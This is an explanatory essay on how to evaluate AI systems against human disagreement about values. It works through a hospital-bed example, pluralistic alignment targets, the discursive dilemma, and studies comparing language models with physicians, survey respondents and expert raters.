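Suppose two patients need the same hospital bed. On a panel asked who should get it, 5% would draw lots and another 5% would choose whichever patient shares their religion. The lottery is a reasonable minority position because it gives both patients an equal chance, but choosing by religion is indefensible in a public hospital. A test that accepts any answer with at least 5% support would accept both.

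A low count can also be a sign that the panel is at fault. Singer notes that in 1958 Broad and others signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the repeal of the law against homosexual acts, when clergymen were not generally in favour of such reforms. A panel of clergymen might have placed Broad's view at the edge of their distribution, but that would not have been an argument against it.

When people estimate a fact, the frequency of an answer is at least some evidence that it is correct, because many people rarely make the same mistake independently. A value judgement, however, may be common because it is well supported or because it suits the people who hold it.

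Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that disagreement is worth preserving only in subjective tasks. For example, one reviewer of an AI system may notice a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with its output. A majority vote would discard her warning as an outlier. But they say that not all minority positions deserve preserving, and that developers should ask people for their reasons and let them respond to one another. In the example of the bed, asking for reasons would quickly distinguish the lottery from religious favouritism.

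They also discuss how an AI system should present disagreement to its users. When competing views are equally justified, a balanced presentation that gives each view similar space may be best. When there is a justified consensus, a proportional presentation may be better, because balance would exaggerate the support for outliers.

This is sensible, but somebody must first judge how well justified each view is, and people in a dispute over values often disagree about that too. Fazelpour and Fleisher also focus on how disagreement improves knowledge and largely set aside its political value. Their framework is therefore more useful for finding overlooked facts and arguments than for settling a conflict between people who have heard all the arguments and still want different things.

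### Three targets for an AI system

If there is no single right answer for a system to match, its developers need another target. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- **Overton pluralism.** The system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
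- **Steerable pluralism.** The system takes a question and a chosen perspective, such as a culture or an ethical theory, and gives an answer that follows from that perspective.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

For the bed, an Overton-pluralistic system would explain the case for saving the most lives, the most years of life, the first arrival or the winner of a lottery. That could help a committee think, but it would not decide who gets the bed. The system's developers also need to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions, such as for safety. The reliance on popular support has the same weakness as the 5% threshold. Sorensen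 and colleagues also warn of false balance if the developers draw the window badly, and suggest showing how much support each answer has.

If 60% of the population would give the bed to the younger patient, a distributionally pluralistic system would do so 60% of the time. This is a weighted lottery, which perhaps nobody in the population supports. The system would also act on a harmful view in proportion to the share of people who hold it, although Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. They recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population or trying out survey questions, where the purpose is to reproduce the spread of opinion.

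Steerable pluralism fits the decision best. The hospital chooses a rule through a process that people accept, and the system applies it. Evaluators then have a right answer again, at least where the rule is clear. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, in which a model adopts an individual user's values, as steerable pluralism. But if the system adopted the values of whichever doctor was on duty, a patient's chance of getting the bed would depend on the rota.

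Evaluators also need to check how the system reaches its decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on decisions made by organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy in their final answers scored very differently on how well their decision process matched the organisation's values. Like the program that seemed to detect pneumonia, a system that gives the right answers for other reasons could depart from the hospital's rule in an unusual case.

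### When majority answers contradict one another

An evaluator might follow the panel's majority on each question to avoid choosing a rule, but the resulting decisions can be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose that in another case three doctors disagree about a younger patient's prognosis. They agree that she should get the bed ahead of someone who arrived earlier only if she has a reasonable chance of surviving (P) and years of life matter more than who arrived first (Q).

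| | P | Q | P and Q (she gets the bed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Doctor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", which is a contradiction. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

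Larger panels don't solve the problem. If 60% of a very large panel accepts P, 60% accepts Q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% will accept both, so the contradiction is practically certain.

A system that gave the majority's answer to all three questions would contradict itself and still get a perfect score on Calderon and colleagues' measure for comparing models, because that measure scores each answer separately. An evaluator can detect the contradiction by asking related questions together and checking whether the answers are consistent.

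List and Pettit prove that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. No method of combining judgements on connected questions like these can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, as long as each person is consistent;
- give every person equal weight;
- decide every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from them.

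A group therefore has to give something up. Discussion may bring its members' views close enough together that contradictions don't arise. If the group has an odd number of members, and they can be lined up so that each statement's supporters are all on one side and its opponents all on the other, the majority's answers will match those of the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. The group can also let one person decide, or leave some questions unanswered.

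Another option is to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. In the example, the younger patient would then get the bed, although two of the three doctors think she shouldn't. This is useful for decisions that mix facts and values, because different panels can vote on different premises. Doctors could decide P, and a broader panel of patients and members of the public could decide Q.

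List and Pettit point out that people won't always agree on which statements should come first. Facts and values are also hard to separate cleanly. Doctors can estimate that the patient has a 40% chance of surviving, but whether 40% is "reasonable" depends on what else the hospital could do with the bed. The hospital would have to ask the doctors for the percentage and the broader panel for the threshold.

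## What have experiments found when AI was compared with the spread of human value judgements?

An early experiment measured how people rated an AI's moral explanations rather than its decisions. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed US adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair and a university student wrote the other. The 286 people in the final sample, who did not know this at first, rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, they identified which one more often than chance would predict.

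The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, so they were not experts, although the researchers selected their best answers. People may also have been rating the writing. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that sophisticated language may affect how intelligent a model seems in such tests. Preferring a model's explanation of why armed robbery is wrong also doesn't show how the model would judge questions that divide people. More recent experiments compare the model's choices with people's.

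### Dilemmas that divide physicians

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, compiled 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations. In one, a physician must decide whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Twenty-five US physicians each chose once per case, while twelve language models each chose ten times per case, at a setting that allows random variation.

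The published figures imply that the physicians split 18 to 7 in the median case, and 16 to 9 or closer in about a quarter of cases. Of the 12 models, 11 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. If a model's answers followed an 18 to 7 split, it would give the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 18% of cases, but the typical model did so in 82%. The models' answers also didn't vary more in cases where the physicians disagreed more.

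This result shows that repeated answers from one model can't stand in for a panel of physicians. It isn't evidence that a model is more rigid than a doctor, because each physician answered only once and might also have chosen the same option every time if asked ten times.

*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* compared how nephrologists (kidney specialists) and eight language models answered the same questions about when to take a tissue sample. On the question with the least agreement, 31.6% of the nephrologists and one of the eight models chose the nephrologists' most common answer. On the question with the most agreement, 66.5% of the nephrologists and four of the models chose it. The researchers concluded that the models reflected the nephrologists' uncertainty, though the difference between one and four models is weak evidence.

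The kidney study measured the spread across different models, so the two studies don't really conflict. Chandak and colleagues also found that their 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually consults only one model.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, tested five models three times each on 60 shorter dilemmas. Each model gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, partly because the researchers used a setting that reduces random variation. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance. The study had no panel of physicians, so it can't show whether doctors would agree more or less often on the same cases.

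### Which values a model favours

A model that always gives the same answer to a case may still have priorities like a physician's. To look for such a pattern over many cases, Chandak and colleagues used four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. Reviewers marked whether each recommendation promotes, violates or doesn't affect each value. The researchers then fitted this formula to each decision-maker's choices:

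log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ wᵥ Δᵥ

Δᵥ is how much better option 1 serves value v than option 2 does, on a scale from −2 to 2. The weight wᵥ shows how strongly that value seems to influence the decision-maker. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

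These shares make differences look larger than they are in practice. If a decision-maker chose autonomy 65% of the time over another value that was equally affected, autonomy's share would be about ten times as large as the other value's. The shares also depend on the reviewers' marks. When other physicians marked the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, and the new marks changed the top value for six of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, so it is more reliable than any claim about a model's top value.

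A model can also fall inside the physicians' range fairly easily. Each physician made only 50 choices, so some of the spread among them may be noise, which widens the range. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the data could not rule out equal weights for all four values. The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centres, and its members were experts in medicine but not necessarily in ethics.

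The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, they mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of a dilemma equally. A doctor who read only the explanation might think the model was undecided, although it would almost always recommend the same option if asked again.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes a similar pattern for open-ended questions. Training a language model to be a helpful assistant tends to replace several different answers with one longer answer that combines their content.

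### How many viewpoints fit in one answer

Overton pluralism requires a single answer to present all the reasonable views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 US adults, chosen to represent the population and not for expertise. The 60 questions covered politics, religion, work and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their view.

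The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average, and the OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered. On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the largest, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity, under which this answer would score 0.66.

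The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give an average score of 0.17, so the models covered a little over two of the roughly six viewpoints on a typical question. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is still only 0.69.

About 60 participants answered each question, and on average just over half of them were in the largest viewpoint group. Each of the other viewpoints had only around six people, so one low rating can determine whether an answer covers that viewpoint.

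The ranking of models also depends on the questions. In an earlier study with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest. In the full study, DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall, but it came last on the 15 political questions, where o4-mini came first. On those questions, other raters tended to see models with higher OvertonScores as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and neutrality). With only seven models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time.

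Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time. Seven of the eight models therefore had human ratings in both rankings, which raises the correlation. The table shows the scores on the political questions.

| Model | Score from people's ratings | Score from Gemini's predictions |
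| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. The predictions may be good enough for a rough estimate, but not for choosing the most pluralistic model.

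Other automatic scores have similar problems. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), one method's score rose from 31.4 to 60.3 when the researchers changed the scoring program, although the top-scoring method did not change.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonScore always improves when an answer covers another viewpoint, even though adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and long answers are harder to read. This criticism of the formula is fair, but in practice people might feel less well represented when their view takes up less of the answer, which would lower the score.

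*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in online discussions. It found that the models covered fewer of those claims after the user revealed a belief. A test that uses only neutral questions would not detect this drop.

### Simulated philosophers and survey answers

Researchers have also compared models with the distribution of survey answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard method, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the probability it assigns to each answer's letter. This gives a distribution without repeated sampling.

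A close match between a model's probabilities and the split in people's answers can be misleading. If 52% of people answer yes and 48% answer no, a model that ignored the question and gave each answer a probability of one half would be only two percentage points off. Researchers should therefore report how closely equal probabilities would have matched people's answers.

Another approach is to have a model play many people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used data on 277 professional philosophers and asked seven models to answer survey questions as each of them. The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another systematically less than the real ones did.

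A model can make a divided group look unanimous even if each of its guesses is sensible. If 60% of philosophers with a certain background hold a view, the best guess for each of them is that they hold it. A model that always makes the best guess would be right 60% of the time, but it would predict that the whole group agrees.

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports a better match, with simulated physicists and philosophers of science differing only modestly from real ones in their average agreement with statements about scientific realism. For the philosophers, the prompts included their stated philosophical views, which makes the task much easier than guessing from demographic information. Even so, in one comparison the simulated people's scores formed a bell-shaped curve, while the real people's were spread almost evenly, with slightly more at the high end.

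### Predicting individual raters

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for programs that predict how people will disagree. The 2021 edition combined six existing datasets, and the 2023 edition focused on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. The third edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). These are mostly questions of interpretation, so the results bear only indirectly on values. Most of the ratings came from ordinary people recruited online, not experts.

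Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each rater's answer, or both. On irony, the best distribution score was 0.422, which means the predicted share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A program that gave every item the same distribution was off by 26 points. Part of the error comes from the small panels, which averaged about five people. If the population were evenly split on an item, the share in a random panel of five would differ from the true share by 19 points on average.

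Individual raters' answers were harder to predict on the irony dataset, which had 506 raters. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Systems did much better on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled nearly everything, but the leading systems there also used those people's written explanations.

The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Demographic details may be more useful when a system has little other information. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new rater's answers.

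### Choosing the panel openly

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whoever judges which views are reasonable determines whose range of opinion a benchmark measures. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of whose opinions count explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would answer. The developer decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury and in what proportions, and the system predicts the jury's verdict.

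For example, suppose 70% of the group that a comment targets would call it toxic, but only 30% of other people would. A jury of 12 with nobody from the targeted group would cast 3.6 votes for "toxic" on average, while a jury with eight members from that group would cast 6.8, a majority. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries for online comments, their choices changed 14% of the outcomes. The method lets other people see and dispute the choice of jury, but it doesn't show which jury is right. It also depends on predicting individuals' judgements accurately, and the irony results suggest this is difficult.

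DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023, reduces the need for such predictions by including many more ratings. In one part, more than 100 US raters, who were ordinary people rather than safety experts, judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset records the raters' gender, age and ethnicity, so an evaluator can see whether a response that most people consider safe worries a particular group. Results for small groups are still imprecise. If half of a group of 20 raters call a response unsafe, the standard error of that share is 11 percentage points.

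Chandak and colleagues kept each physician's answers separate, so other researchers can build different panels from them. They also discuss juries of AI models with different priorities, but warn that choosing the models and weighting their votes is a value judgement.

### Experts who change their minds

Matching even one expert can be difficult. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, score business proposals as each of nine experts did. The experts, who worked in language technology research or the IT industry, rated proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

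Without any information about the expert, the model gave exactly the same score as the expert 16% of the time on average. Training it on a small number of the expert's scores raised this to 33%. Editing the model directly, using a description of the expert's background, gave 29%. Adding the expert's own account of how they score proposals to that description lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on criteria they can't put into words, or their accounts, which they wrote after scoring, may not describe what they did. The editing method may also have handled longer descriptions badly.

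About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved up or down by one point. These results are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

If the figure is typical, the trained model's 33% is close to how often experts exactly repeat their own scores. But all of the experts' new scores were within one point of their old ones, while the edited model was off by two points or more 42% of the time. An evaluator should therefore measure both how often an expert repeats a score and how much the score changes.

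Lin and colleagues also found that the model did better on qualities they consider easier to judge from the proposal itself. Its average accuracy during editing was 36% on technical validity and 4% on innovativeness. Random guessing would score above 4% on any ordinary rating scale, so the model was probably consistently too generous or too harsh. That kind of error might be easy to correct, and it doesn't show that a model can't learn to rate innovativeness. A larger model might also do better.

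### Models that judge one another

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, compare models' values without using human answers at all. They write a "constitution", a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. Two models respond to the same situation, and a third decides which response fits the constitution better. After many such comparisons, software calculates how much each judge trusts each model. The final scores satisfy

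tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is judge i's trust in model j, and tᵢ is judge i's own score. A model therefore scores well if high-scoring models trust it.

Suppose models A and B each give 45% of their trust to A, 45% to B and 10% to C, while C gives 20% to A, 20% to B and 60% to itself. A plain average would give C a score of 0.27. The formula gives it 0.20 because it puts more weight on the ratings from A and B, which each give C only 10%. As with the outvoted specialist, C would get this low score even if it were the only model that judged kindness well.

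The researchers tested the method on 15 models answering difficult science questions. The judges did not see the correct answers, but the resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. That is a good result, though it depends on models that know more science also being better at recognising correct answers. Chang and colleagues assume that values work the same way, so a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. They acknowledge that this may not be true of every trait, since a plain-spoken model isn't necessarily good at recognising plain speech.

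They also asked people to compare responses for kindness. In their overall assessments of the models, people disagreed with the AI judges about as much as they disagreed with one another. The AI judges therefore did well by the interchangeability standard, but the participants were not moral experts, and people and models may share the same biases.

When the researchers told five models to adopt different characters, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist, the character explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model explained 21%. A high score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, as judged by a particular group of models. A developer can use it to check whether training made a model seem kinder to that group, but not to find out how many people would accept the constitution's idea of kindness.
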